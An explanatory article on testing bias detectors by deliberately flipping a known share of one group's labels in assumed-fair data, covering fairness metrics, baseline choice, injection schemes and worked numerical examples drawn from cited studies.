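# Validating Bias Detectors by Flipping Labels in Fair Data

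## What does it mean to test a bias detector by flipping labels?

A bias detector is a procedure for checking whether a dataset, or a model that learned from it, treats one group of people worse than another. It may be a single number, a statistical test or a search through many subgroups, with a rule for when to report bias. Demand for detectors is growing, partly because the EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data. How they should do so is still undefined, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Label flipping tests the detectors themselves. A tester takes data assumed to be fair, changes a known share of one group's recorded outcomes from favorable to unfavorable, and checks whether the detector reports bias.

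Testers flip labels in fair data because real data don't show which decisions were biased. Suppose a detector reports that a lender's records are unfair to women. Nobody has a list of the women the lender wronged, so nobody can check the report. Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which choosing the right metric requires knowing which biases the data contain, and finding those biases requires a metric. Injection, the deliberate addition of a known amount of bias, avoids this problem because the tester knows what they added.

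The idea is at least a decade old. To test *FairTest* (2015), a tool that searches for subgroups whom an algorithm treats differently, its developers generated about a million artificial users from US census figures and gave them random outcomes unrelated to income. They then planted income disparities in ten subgroups and counted how many the tool found. They also ran the tool on four applications and two well-known social datasets, where no such count was possible. More recently, *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) builds artificial cities, makes the decision system fair in some and unfair in others, and runs an audit without revealing which is which.

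### Biased labels and biased models

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as "repaid" or "hired". A positive label means the favourable outcome. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, on which the tester is checking for unfair treatment. In the examples below, group B suffers the harm and group A is the comparison.

Label bias exists when the recorded labels differ from the deserved or true ones in a way that depends on group. Hinnefeld and Mammo give the example of a school district that wants to predict misbehaviour but has no direct record of it, only records of suspensions. If teachers and principals suspend Black children more readily for the same conduct, then "suspended" is a biased stand-in for "misbehaved".

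It is hard to tell how much of a gap in real data comes from label bias. In North Carolina's public schools, 21% of Black students received a suspension in a given year, against 8% of White students. Shi and Zhu (2022), in *Equal time for equal crime?*, compared Black and White students who took part in the same incident and found that the Black student was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be suspended. That is about 6% of the overall gap among students whom schools had reported for an infraction. The rest could come from differences in behaviour, differences between schools, or bias that the comparison leaves out, such as bias in whom teachers report. National figures in *K-12 Education* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, also show Black girls receiving harsher punishments than White girls for similar infractions. This is decent evidence that the bias exists,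 but even with ten years of statewide records that link students to incidents, nobody can say exactly how many of the labels are wrong, or which ones, and one would need to know that to grade a detector.

Biased labels and a biased model are different problems, though the first tends to cause the second, because training rewards a model for agreeing with its labels. Removing race from the inputs is a weak defence, since other inputs can carry the same information. Hinnefeld and Mammo mention redlining, in which US mortgage lenders used zip codes as a proxy for race. But a model can also serve group B badly when every label is correct, and flipped labels don't always change its predictions.

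A detector can therefore be right about the data and wrong about the model. One of the experiments in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) isolates this case. The researchers made one input correlate with the protected attribute, at strengths from 0 to 1, but kept the model itself fair. Detectors that worked from the input data raised a false alarm. (The planted unfairness here was in an input and not in the labels, but the confusion is the same.)

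### What the detector examines

When testing a detector by flipping labels, it helps to know whether it examines the labels alone, a model's predictions alone, or the predictions compared with the labels. For example, AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, has one class of metrics that takes a single dataset and computes how often each group has a positive label. Another class takes two datasets, one with ground-truth labels and one with predictions, and can compute error rates for each group.

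An invented lender makes the differences concrete. It has 100 past borrowers in each group, and a model that would approve or refuse each of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Label "repaid", model approves | 40 | 30 |
| Label "repaid", model refuses | 10 | 20 |
| Label "defaulted", model approves | 10 | 5 |
| Label "defaulted", model refuses | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Three rates summarise each column. The rate of positive outcomes, R, is the share of the group that the model approves, which is 50% for A and 35% for B. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of people with a positive label whom the model approves, which is 80% for A (40 of 50) and 60% for B (30 of 50). The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people with a negative label whom the model approves, which is 20% for A and 10% for B.

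- Statistical parity difference = R(B) − R(A) = 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15
- Disparate impact ratio = R(B) / R(A) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70
- Equal opportunity difference = TPR(B) − TPR(A) = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20
- Equalized odds difference = the larger of |TPR(B) − TPR(A)| and |FPR(B) − FPR(A)| = the larger of 0.20 and 0.10 = 0.20

Statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio use only outcomes, so computing them on predictions doesn't require knowing who repaid. They can also be computed on the labels, by counting "repaid" in place of "approved". The lender's table then gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, because each group has 50 people who repaid, even though the same metrics show a clear gap in the predictions. A reported "statistical parity difference" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed on the labels or the predictions.

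Equal opportunity difference and equalized odds difference need labels as ground truth, because the true positive rate depends on which borrowers count as deserving. This is a problem when the labels themselves are suspected of bias. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, warns that where the data contain historical biases "the original labels may hold little value" for these metrics. A flipping test also creates a second set of labels, so the tester must choose between the clean labels from before the injection and the corrupted ones from after it. Hinnefeld and Mammo compared predictions with the labels the model had trained on, which in the biased runs were the corrupted ones. An auditor in the field would have to do the same. The choice can change the result considerably, so a tester should always state it.

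The sign of a metric also varies between sources. Ceccon and colleagues subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's, so harm is positive in their work and negative in the list above. Fairlearn's parity difference is the absolute gap between the highest and lowest rates. It can show that groups differ, but a tester who wants to know whether the detector identified the correct group as harmed needs a signed metric.

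### The five steps

With those pieces in place, the test goes as follows.

1. **Choose a baseline dataset** and treat its labels as fair. It may be synthetic, or a set of real records with little visible gap between groups.
2. **Corrupt the labels** at a chosen rate and in a chosen direction. In the simplest scheme, which Ceccon and colleagues use, the tester picks a flip rate f and changes that share of group B's positive labels to negative. With f = 0.2, the lender's table loses 10 of group B's 50 "repaid" labels and group A's stay as they were.
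3. **Train a model** on the corrupted labels, if the detector examines predictions. A model from before the flipping would go on making the same predictions, and an outcome-only metric would have nothing new to pick up. A detector that examines only labels can skip this step.
4. **Run the detector**, without giving it the flip rate or (unless its ordinary users would have them) the clean labels.
5. **Compare the verdict with the injection.** Did the detector raise an alarm, and did it point to group B?

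A detector might compute the disparate impact ratio on the labels and raise an alarm when the ratio falls below 0.8. This threshold is the "four-fifths rule" from US federal employment law. According to Fairlearn, people often misapply the rule elsewhere. At f = 0.1, group B keeps 45 positive labels and the ratio is 45/50 = 0.90, so the detector misses the bias. At f = 0.3, the ratio is 0.70 and the detector raises an alarm. With real samples, chance can move the ratio across the threshold, so testers repeat the exercise many times and report the share of trials that end in an alarm.

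Hinnefeld and Mammo's experiment is an example of a complete design. They started with records of about 130,000 US citizens, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely that person was to sign up for a state agency's services. For the baseline in their first experiment, they kept only the white citizens and reassigned race at random, which removed any real difference between the groups. To add label bias, they gave positive labels to people marked white at a score of 0.3 and to people marked black at 0.7, while the unbiased version used 0.5 for everyone. This helps one group as well as harming the other, so it is less targeted than a one-sided flip. They also biased who got into the sample, which let them make four datasets with neither bias, label bias only, sampling bias only, and both. They trained a classifier on each dataset and computed six metrics on its predictions for people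 it had not trained on.

A test of a bias detector needs to include data with no injected bias, because a detector that always reports bias could otherwise pass for a good one. In the first experiment, all six metrics rated the dataset with neither bias the least biased of the four. In the second, the researchers kept the real race labels and declared the original data to be the truth, although about 12% of the Black citizens and 54% of the white ones had positive labels. Every metric then registered substantial bias even when none had been injected. Someone who had run only the biased versions would have seen large values and concluded that the metrics had detected the injected bias. Whether the readings on the original data were false alarms depends on whether one accepts that data as fair, and Hinnefeld and Mammo concede that their score came from an earlier model and could itself be biased.

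As a further control, Ceccon and colleagues built three measures, one each for label bias, underrepresentation of a group, and proxies (inputs that reveal group membership), and injected each bias separately. The label-bias measure should rise with the flip rate but stay roughly level when the tester removes members of group B or adds a proxy. A measure that moved in all three cases would show only that something had changed, which is less useful to someone deciding what to fix.

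Neither of these studies quite reaches a verdict in the sense of step five. Hinnefeld and Mammo had an established threshold for only one of their six metrics, and Ceccon and colleagues offer none for theirs, so both studies compared values across datasets. This tests whether a metric changes in the right direction, but it doesn't yet test a detector, because a detector's user will have only one dataset and one value, with no unaltered copy for comparison.

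Flipping labels can also test whether a detector finds individual wrong labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used a dataset of chest X-rays and changed 20% of the "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) labels to "no pleural effusion". They trained one model on the original labels and one on the corrupted labels, then scored each training image by how much it contributed to the second model's mistakes. Because they knew which labels they had flipped, they could check whether those images scored highest. On a simpler task with handwritten digits, where they relabelled a fifth of the nines as fours, a threshold on the score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the others. The flips depended on the image's class, not on any protected group, so this is evidence about finding wrong labels more than about finding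 unfair ones.

### Testing a detector is different from testing a remedy

Much of the work that injects bias into data has another purpose, which is to test whether a method for removing bias works. The software in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) injects bias into the training data, applies a remedy, and compares the resulting predictions with the true labels from before the injection. *FairSelect* (2026) likewise pairs a baseline synthetic dataset with versions that each carry a specific bias, to see which fairness techniques correct which problem. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) tests eight remedies in a similar way on real student records.

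Tests of remedies share their first two or three steps with tests of detectors, but their results are mostly not evidence about detectors. A remedy passes if the repaired model's predictions come close to the clean labels, which can happen without anybody having noticed the bias. A detector only has to raise an alarm that matches the injection, and it may offer no clue about how to repair the model.

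Clean labels are also used differently in testing a remedy than in testing a detector. A remedy needs to be scored against them, because leaving them out can be badly misleading. In one demonstration by Akpinar and colleagues, a remedy seemed to improve the model as the bias grew, but only when they scored it on biased data. Against the clean labels, the improvement was slight. Giving a detector the clean labels would usually be cheating, since its users won't have any. Ceccon and colleagues use both set-ups in one paper. They measure how much flipped labels harm a model by scoring it on unaltered test data. To test detection, they assume a practitioner with no unbiased source of data, so they give the detector training and test data with the same flips in both.

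## Where does a fair starting dataset come from?

A tester who flips 20% of group B's positive labels knows how much bias they added, but not how much was there before. Nobody can check the earlier bias in real records, so calling a baseline dataset fair is always an assumption. Testers differ in how they make that assumption plausible and in what they mean by "fair".

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, which some biasing process has distorted into the data people have. Two meanings of "fair" matter most here. The fair world might have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has a positive label. Or people with the same features might have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Base rates can then still differ if the groups have different features.

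A dataset can easily be fair in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of borrowers with a steady job repay, as do 40% of those without one. If half of A and 30% of B have steady jobs, then A's base rate is 60% and B's is 52%. This lender's records are fair by the second meaning but eight percentage points off by the first. Intermediate definitions allow only some features (the job, say, but not the postcode) to justify a difference.

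### Shuffling the groups

The most thorough method is to take real records, ignore the true groups, and assign people to A and B at random. Any flaws in the original labels then affect both groups equally, apart from chance, so the data are fair by both meanings. Reshuffling is also easy to repeat, so the tester can run as many bias-free trials as they want. Hinnefeld and Mammo shuffled race in their first experiment for the same reason. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, proposed an early version for testing fair learning algorithms, in which the tester adds a random attribute unrelated to the outcome and then biases the data against it.

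But shuffling breaks the link between group and everything else. In real data, occupation and working hours are correlated with sex. After a shuffle they aren't, so a model that doesn't receive group as an input can't learn to treat B differently, however many of B's labels the tester flips. A detector that examines the predictions may then correctly report no bias.

Shuffled data can also make a detector look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of "no bias". In the strong version, features and outcomes have the same distribution in both groups, which is what shuffling produces. In the weak version, only the chosen metric is equal, which is usually what an auditor wants to know about. The paper studies permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and raise an alarm if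 the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. A test set to a 5% false alarm rate achieves that rate under the strong version, but can raise false alarms much more often under the weak one.

An invented case shows how much worse. A has 900 people whose credit scores have a standard deviation of 1, B has 100 people with a standard deviation of 2, and the averages are equal. The variance of the gap between the sample averages is really 4/100 + 1/900 = 0.041. The permutation test mixes the groups, gets a pooled variance of 1.3, and works with 1.3 × (1/100 + 1/900) = 0.014. Its false alarm rate comes out near 25%. On a shuffled baseline the same detector would score its advertised 5% and pass. (The remedy that DiCiccio and colleagues recommend is to divide the gap by its estimated standard error before comparing.)

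Some baselines keep artificial groups but restore a link between group and features. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used images of tumour cells, where the label is an outline of the cell. They tinted some of the images and treated those as group B, so that a model could tell the groups apart by colour. *fAux* (2022) describes a pipeline that merges records from two real datasets, with a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how strongly label and group depend on each other. At 0, the label is unrelated to group, but the features keep much of the noise and irregularity of real data.

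### Choosing real data with a small gap

Legast and colleagues wanted real groups as well as real features, so they looked for datasets in which the groups already had similar outcomes. *Student* covers pupils on a Portuguese course, with a passing grade as the positive label. OULAD, the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset, covers online students, with a pass or a distinction as the positive label. They used one science and technology course and one social science course from OULAD, partly because an earlier analysis had found that gender had very little effect on results.

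| Baseline | People | Group treated as disadvantaged | Statistical parity difference | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys (41%) | −0.057 | 85% |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | Boys (50%) | 0.0 | 81% |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | Men (82%) | −0.025 | 48% |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | Men (12%) | −0.026 | 49% |

They then assume that the people in each dataset are a representative sample and that each received the label they deserved. They acknowledge that real data may be biased, but argue that one can still study the difference between the original and its corrupted copies. That seems right for their purpose of comparing remedies. The argument is weaker for testing detectors, because a detector's result on the original data matters too.

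The gaps in the table are small, but the datasets aren't large enough to estimate them precisely. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.06 for Student and ±0.03 for the OULAD courses, so all three non-zero gaps are compatible with no underlying difference, and also with a difference about twice the measured gap.

A more basic problem is that choosing data because a metric reads near zero builds that metric's definition of fairness into the test. Selecting on statistical parity difference, for example, means selecting for equal base rates. A detector that applies the same metric to the labels will report no bias before injection, however good or bad it is. A detector that compares people with similar features might correctly report bias in the same data, and the tester would record a false alarm. The terminology makes this problem easy to miss, because Legast and colleagues associate equal base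 rates with the assumption that "we are all equal", while Favier and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for equal chances given the same features.

The statistical parity difference can also be zero because two differences cancel. In the invented lender example, suppose instead that 70% of B have steady jobs. With correct labels, B's base rate would be 68%, against 60% for A. If the lender wrongly records 12% of B's repaid loans as defaults, B's rate drops to 60% and the statistical parity difference is 0. A tester who relied on this metric would accept the dataset as fair, even though its labels are biased against B.

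Cancellation can also happen within a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) points out that parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subsets, so a lender could refuse young women, favour older ones, and still show parity for women overall. Fish and colleagues give the example of closing a gender pay gap by giving raises to randomly chosen women. Parikh and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own detector, which scores whether outlines are too large or too small. A score near zero can mean few errors, or many errors in both directions.

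StudentBalanced shows how a dataset can reach zero disparity through selective sampling. The original data contain 383 girls and 266 boys, and 50 of each failed. To equalise the groups, Legast and colleagues randomly removed 117 girls who had passed. If the girls had earned their better results, the balanced version is a skewed sample of a fair class, and its zero disparity comes from the skew. Legast and colleagues themselves cite Favier and colleagues, who point out that zero disparity in selectively sampled data doesn't imply zero disparity in the fair world.

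### Simulating the whole population

In a simulation the tester writes the rules, so there is no hidden history to worry about. The simulator in Baumann (2025), *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, which first appeared in a 2023 paper, is a clear example. In simplified notation, each person has resources R (such as salary), another trait Q (such as the part of the city they live in), and a group G, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. A score decides the true label:

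S = aR − bQ − hG + noise

The label is positive if S exceeds a cut-off. The recorded label is positive if a second score, S − mG + noise, exceeds the same cut-off. The parameter h represents historical bias, a real disadvantage that society has imposed on B, and m represents measurement bias, an error in the records. Further parameters can lower B's resources or shift its other traits. When all these parameters are zero, the groups are interchangeable and the baseline is fair in both senses.

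Whether h has to be zero is a moral question. The simulator assumes that without bias the groups would have equal abilities, so any h above zero counts as bias. Baumann contrasts this with a "what you see is what you get" view, under which accurately recorded differences are legitimate. Somebody who holds that view could accept a population with a large h as a fair baseline and would object only to m. Nobody can settle the dispute from the data, because h and m enter the equations in the same way. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) merges the two into a single label bias for that reason. It reuses the simulator to make datasets of 10,000 people.

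Setting everything to zero also brings back the weakness of shuffling, since no feature then differs between the groups. More realistic simulations give the groups different circumstances, which makes it easy to mistake "no bias added" for "fair". Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, built a loan market of simulated people, or agents. Members of group A start with wealth between 50 and 89, and members of group B with between 30 and 59. A's members have a 90% chance of having a job, against 70% for B, and are twice as likely to own a house. Agents with enough trust, which depends on education and wealth, join a network whose members sometimes exchange money, and most of B's members don't get in. The simulation then gives each applicant a qualification score and approves the loan if the score passes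 a threshold.

Explicit bias is a separate setting, β, which ranges from 0 to 0.6 and multiplies A's scores by 1 + β and B's by 1 − β. (The simulator also flips 5% of labels at random, but this is noise and not label bias, because the chance of a flip doesn't depend on group.) With β at 0 and equal numbers in each group, a classifier trained on the results approved 63.0% of A and 14.7% of B. Inácio and colleagues intended this gap, since they were modelling structural inequality, and they describe the β = 0 setting only as having no *explicit* bias. But a tester who used this data as a fair baseline would start with a statistical parity difference of −0.48, and almost any detector based on that metric would flag bias.

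Other people can recreate simulated baselines exactly. *FairSelect*, for instance, generates its clinical datasets from fixed random seeds. But a simulated population may have only the complications its designer thought of, so a detector could do well on it and poorly on real records.

### Taking a familiar dataset as it stands

The easiest option is to use a well-known dataset without claiming that it's fair. Ceccon and colleagues did this with Adult (US census records, where the label is an income above $50,000), COMPAS (criminal defendants, where the positive label is not reoffending) and several others. They call their unaltered test data "unbiased", but explain in a footnote that they mean only that the data are a random sample of the original dataset, with no bias added. The data are therefore fair only relative to the versions with added bias.

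The table gives the base rates for five of their eight comparisons and the disparate impact ratios those rates imply. The last two columns show how far group B's true positive rate fell below group A's for models trained on the original labels and on labels flipped at a rate of 0.2, respectively.

| Dataset and groups (A / B) | Base rates | Ratio | Gap at f = 0 | Gap at f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
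| Adult, men / women | 31% / 11% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Adult, married / not married | 45% / 7% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| COMPAS, white / Black | 61% / 48% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Folktables (employment), white / other | 57% / 50% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| NIH chest X-rays, men / women | 41% / 40% | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A detector that applied the four-fifths rule to these labels would flag Adult and COMPAS before anyone flipped a label. Only Folktables and the X-rays would pass among the eight comparisons. On the other six, the detection rate and the false alarm rate would both be 100%.

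COMPAS is an especially awkward baseline for testing label bias. Ceccon and colleagues note that US policing targets poorer neighbourhoods and so biases crime data against Black citizens. The dataset may therefore already contain the kind of bias a tester would inject. They also concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. COMPAS is still attractive because its features, its group sizes and the links between them are real, and testers can still check whether a measure rises with the flip rate.

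### What existing bias does to the result

For statistical parity difference on the labels, the effect of the baseline is simple arithmetic. If B's base rate is p, flipping a share f of its positive labels lowers that rate by f × p, so

difference after injection = difference before − f × p

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the difference falls below −0.1, and 10% of the boys' passes in Legast and colleagues' data are flipped to fails. The boys' base rate is 0.81, so the flips lower the difference by 0.081. In Student, the difference goes from −0.057 to −0.138 and the detector raises an alarm. In StudentBalanced, it goes from 0 to −0.081 and the detector misses the same injection. The existing gap in Student makes the detector look more sensitive.

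Suppose instead that the tester decides to harm the girls, whose pass rate is higher. The girls' pass rate minus the boys' starts at +0.057. Flipping 6.6% of the girls' passes to fails brings this difference to 0, so by this metric the corrupted dataset looks fairer than the original.

Hidden errors also make the stated amount of bias wrong. If 10% of the positive labels that B deserved were already negative, and the tester flips 20% of the rest, then 28% are now negative, but the tester reports a flip rate of 20%.

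The same problem arises with models, though the arithmetic is less simple. In Ceccon and colleagues' results, a threshold of 0.3 on the gap in true positive rates would flag bias for unmarried people in the Adult dataset when no labels had been flipped, but would miss a flip rate of 0.2 against women in the same dataset.

Parikh and colleagues' results show how much it helps to start with data in which the detector finds little difference between groups. Their detector estimates the share of each outline that is probably wrong by checking where a model's confident predictions differ from it. On a set of face images, the estimate for women was 3.1% before they added any bias, similar to the men's. It rose to 9.3% when they shrank the outlines for a quarter of the women, and to 15.0% when they did so for half. On a set of skin images, the estimate started at 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2%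 for darker skin. The researchers concluded that these existing differences, in how hard the images were or in how people had outlined them, dominated the signal from the bias they added.

A tester should therefore always report the value of the metric and the share of trials that end in an alarm at zero injection. If that share is high, either the detector is too sensitive or the groups differ in the baseline. Running the detector on a shuffled copy of the same data helps distinguish these causes. If the alarm persists after shuffling, that suggests the detector is too sensitive. If it disappears, it was probably a response to a real difference between the groups, and the tester then has to argue whether that difference is fair.

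## How is a known amount of unfairness put into the labels?

A tester with a baseline dataset needs a rule for deciding which labels to change. Researchers use several rules, and a setting of 0.2 means something different in almost every one. The rule determines how large a gap appears in the labels and which members of group B lose a positive label. The choice of members affects what a model learns from the corrupted data.

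### Random one-way flips

The simplest rule is to change each of group B's positive labels to negative with probability f. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, a method for correcting biased labels, set out the procedure as a short loop:

1. Choose the group to affect, the direction of the change, and a probability.
2. Go through the group's records and select each one with that probability.
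3. Change the selected labels in the chosen direction. (A label that already has the target value stays as it was.)
4. Save a list of the changes.

The saved list lets the tester grade a detector that points to individual labels, and check how much bias really went in.

The effect on the labels is easy to derive. If B has n people and a base rate of p, it starts with np positive labels. Each survives with probability 1 − f, so on average np(1 − f) remain and the base rate falls from p to p(1 − f). If A also has a base rate of p, then

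statistical parity difference = p(1 − f) − p = −fp

disparate impact ratio = p(1 − f) / p = 1 − f

The ratio depends only on the flip rate, but the difference also depends on how common positive labels were before flipping. At f = 0.2, the ratio is always 0.8, while the difference is −0.16 if 80% of people originally had positive labels and −0.01 if 5% did.

The difference also has a limit, because the tester eventually runs out of positive labels to flip. In the original data for Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues' second experiment, only about 12% of the Black citizens had positive labels, so flipping all of them to negative would have moved the difference by about 0.12.

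When each label is flipped with probability f, the share actually flipped varies around f from trial to trial. With 50 positive labels and f = 0.2, an average of 10 are flipped per trial, but 5 or 15 wouldn't be surprising (the standard deviation is 2.8). Jørgensen and colleagues avoided this variation by selecting a fixed 20% of one class. The variation hardly matters for a group of thousands, but for a small group the tester should report the actual flip rate.

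### Harming B, favouring A, or adding noise

A tester can also create a gap by giving group A positive labels it didn't earn. *ProbLog4Fairness* describes label bias with four probabilities: for each group, the chance that a positive label becomes negative and the chance that a negative label becomes positive. If these chances are f and g for some group, its base rate changes from p to

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

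The table shows what happens when the tester flips 20% of the relevant labels, starting from equal base rates of 50% or 10%.

| Injection | Base rates (A / B) from 50% | Difference | Ratio | Base rates (A / B) from 10% | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm B | 50% / 40% | −0.10 | 0.80 | 10% / 8% | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Favour A | 60% / 50% | −0.10 | 0.83 | 28% / 10% | −0.18 | 0.36 |
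| Both | 60% / 40% | −0.20 | 0.67 | 28% / 8% | −0.20 | 0.29 |

When positive labels are rare, favouring A has a much larger effect than harming B, because there are more negative labels to flip. Knowing that 20% of the labels were flipped is therefore not enough to reproduce a test. Sengamedu and Pham argue that real bias usually both penalises the minority and favours the majority. Most injections harm only B, which is easier to analyse but may be less realistic.

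Unlike bias, noise produces errors that don't depend on group. Suppose the tester flips each label, in either direction and in both groups, with probability e. Setting f = g = e in the formula gives a new base rate of e + (1 − 2e)p. Any gap between the groups therefore shrinks to 1 − 2e times its former size, and groups that started equal stay equal, apart from chance. Noise is a useful control because a detector that raises an alarm on noisy but unbiased labels is probably responding to errors in general.

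The synthetic data in *ProbLog4Fairness* have noise of 0.1 in all the label-bias experiments, including those with no bias. Suppose both groups start with 50% positive labels, and 30% of B's positive labels become negative. Without noise, B's positive rate would be 0.15 below the other group's. With noise, it is 0.12 below, so the noise shrinks the gap even though it makes more labels wrong.

People sometimes call noise "symmetric" when it flips both labels at the same rate, e, but only in one group. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes another method for correcting labels, injects noise this way. If the noisy group is B, its base rate, p, changes by e(1 − 2p), which can be positive, negative or zero. With e = 0.2, a base rate of 80% falls to 68%, 50% stays the same, and 10% rises to 26%. In the last case the noise favours the group it was meant to disadvantage. *GFLC* justifies the choice by citing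 earlier experiments in which noise in both labels and noise in negative labels alone led to similar conclusions. Treating the two kinds of noise as interchangeable may be fine for testing corrections, but not for testing detectors, because the correct verdict about the labels is different at each of the three base rates.

### Moving the cut-off or penalising the score

Many labels depend on whether a score, such as an exam grade, is above a cut-off. A tester can inject bias into these labels by using a different cut-off for each group. Hinnefeld and colleagues used 0.3 for people marked white and 0.7 for people marked black.

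To see how much bias this adds, suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. At a cut-off of 0.5, half of each group has a positive label. Raising B's cut-off to 0.7 takes the label away from everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. They are 20% of the group but 40% of its positives, so f = 0.4. Lowering A's cut-off to 0.3 likewise flips 40% of A's negatives. The base rates are now 70% and 30%, a difference of −0.40. This is a very strong injection, twice what the same flip rate would produce if it harmed B alone. (The scores in the original data weren't spread evenly, so the real flip rates would have been different.)

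Legast and colleagues kept one cut-off and lowered the scores of the disadvantaged group instead. They adapted their formula from Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, the paper that introduced the simulator with separate settings for historical and measurement bias. Writing G = 1 for members of B and G = 0 for members of A, the biased score is

biased score = S − β × G × scale + N

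S is the original score, β (from 0 to 1) sets the strength of the bias, and "scale" is half the difference between the lowest and highest scores. N is random noise with an average of zero and a spread of 0.1 times the scale for the *Student* data and 0.2 times for the Open University data. Unlike the penalty, the noise affects both groups.

Suppose that grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, so the scale is 10. Setting β = 0.2 takes two points off each member of B, who now needs a grade of 12 to pass. How many labels this flips depends on how many people were between 10 and 12. Ignoring the noise, three possible distributions of B's grades give quite different answers:

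| B's grades | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Share of passes flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 20 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Bell-shaped, average 12, standard deviation 3 | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| Bell-shaped, average 15, standard deviation 3 | 95% | 84% | 12% |

The "share of passes flipped", or *effective flip rate*, is the share of group B's originally positive labels that are negative after injection. For any method that alters existing labels, the tester can calculate it by comparing the clean and corrupted labels. The tester should also count group B's labels that changed from negative to positive, and changes in both directions for group A, because noise can cause these too.

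The conversion is harder to guess when scores are coarse. The Open University data have only four results: withdrawn, fail, pass and distinction. Suppose these have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a cut-off at 1.5. Without noise, nothing would happen as β rose to 0.33, and then every pass in B would become a negative label at once. Noise smooths out this jump, which is a good reason to use more of it with coarse scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, then β = 0.2 flips about 25% of B's passes and β = 0.4 flips about 63%. (It also flips about 5% of A's passes in both cases.)

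Comparing studies by their settings can therefore be misleading. Legast and colleagues relate their results to those of Ceccon and colleagues, who flipped labels at random. Both used settings from 0 to 1, but a β of 0.2 in the first study needn't match an f of 0.2 in the second. This doesn't undermine the broad conclusion that label bias does a lot of damage, but it would undermine a claim that a detector works "from 0.2 upwards" in both studies.

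Legast and colleagues describe their unbiased baseline as the original data, so the first step up in bias adds both the noise and the penalty. A run with the noise but no penalty would separate their effects.

### Informed flips

Penalties and cut-offs affect people whose scores were close to the boundary. A tester can do something similar in data that have no underlying score by training a model to produce one. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, call this *informed label flipping*. They used it on records of telecoms customers, where a positive label means that the customer left. A company might use predictions of who will leave to decide who gets a special offer, so a positive prediction can be an advantage. Their procedure favours one group:

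1. Train a classifier on the original data and use it to score everyone.
2. Take the members of the chosen group who have negative labels.
3. Rank them from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Change the labels of the top share r to positive.

They flipped a share r of the chosen group's negative labels to positive, using r = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. This raised the group's base rate from about 27% to roughly 45%, 63% and 82%, while the other group's stayed at 26%. Because most of the chosen group's labels were negative, flipping 25% of them raised the base rate by 18 percentage points, whereas flipping 25% of its positive labels would have lowered it by only 7.

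To harm B instead, the tester can reverse the procedure by ranking B's positives and flipping those with the lowest scores first. With the same f, this removes the same number of positive labels as random flipping, so the difference and ratio in the labels are the same, but a model trained on those labels can learn something quite different.

Suppose the invented lender now has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 40 are strong, 20 borderline and 40 weak. Both groups repay at the same rate, and the tester flips 20% of group B's "repaid" labels.

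| Applicants in B | People | "Repaid", clean labels | "Repaid", random flips | "Repaid", informed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 85% | 68% | 85% |
| Borderline | 20 | 70% | 56% | 30% |
| Weak | 40 | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Random flipping multiplies every applicant's apparent chance of repaying by 0.8. Informed flipping leaves the strong applicants' labels unchanged, flips the only two "repaid" labels in the weak group, and flips the other eight in the borderline group.

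Consider a model that can tell the groups apart, learns these rates perfectly, and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. After random flips, it still approves the strong and borderline applicants in both groups, so its decisions show no bias. After informed flips, it refuses B's borderline applicants, so it approves 40 people in B and 60 in A.

Informed flips aren't always more harmful than random ones. If the lender requires a 70% chance, the model trained on random flips refuses everyone in B, including the strong applicants at 68%. The model trained on informed flips still approves those 40 strong applicants. A tester who reports only the flip rate omits how the labels were chosen for flipping, which can determine whether the predictions contain any bias to detect.

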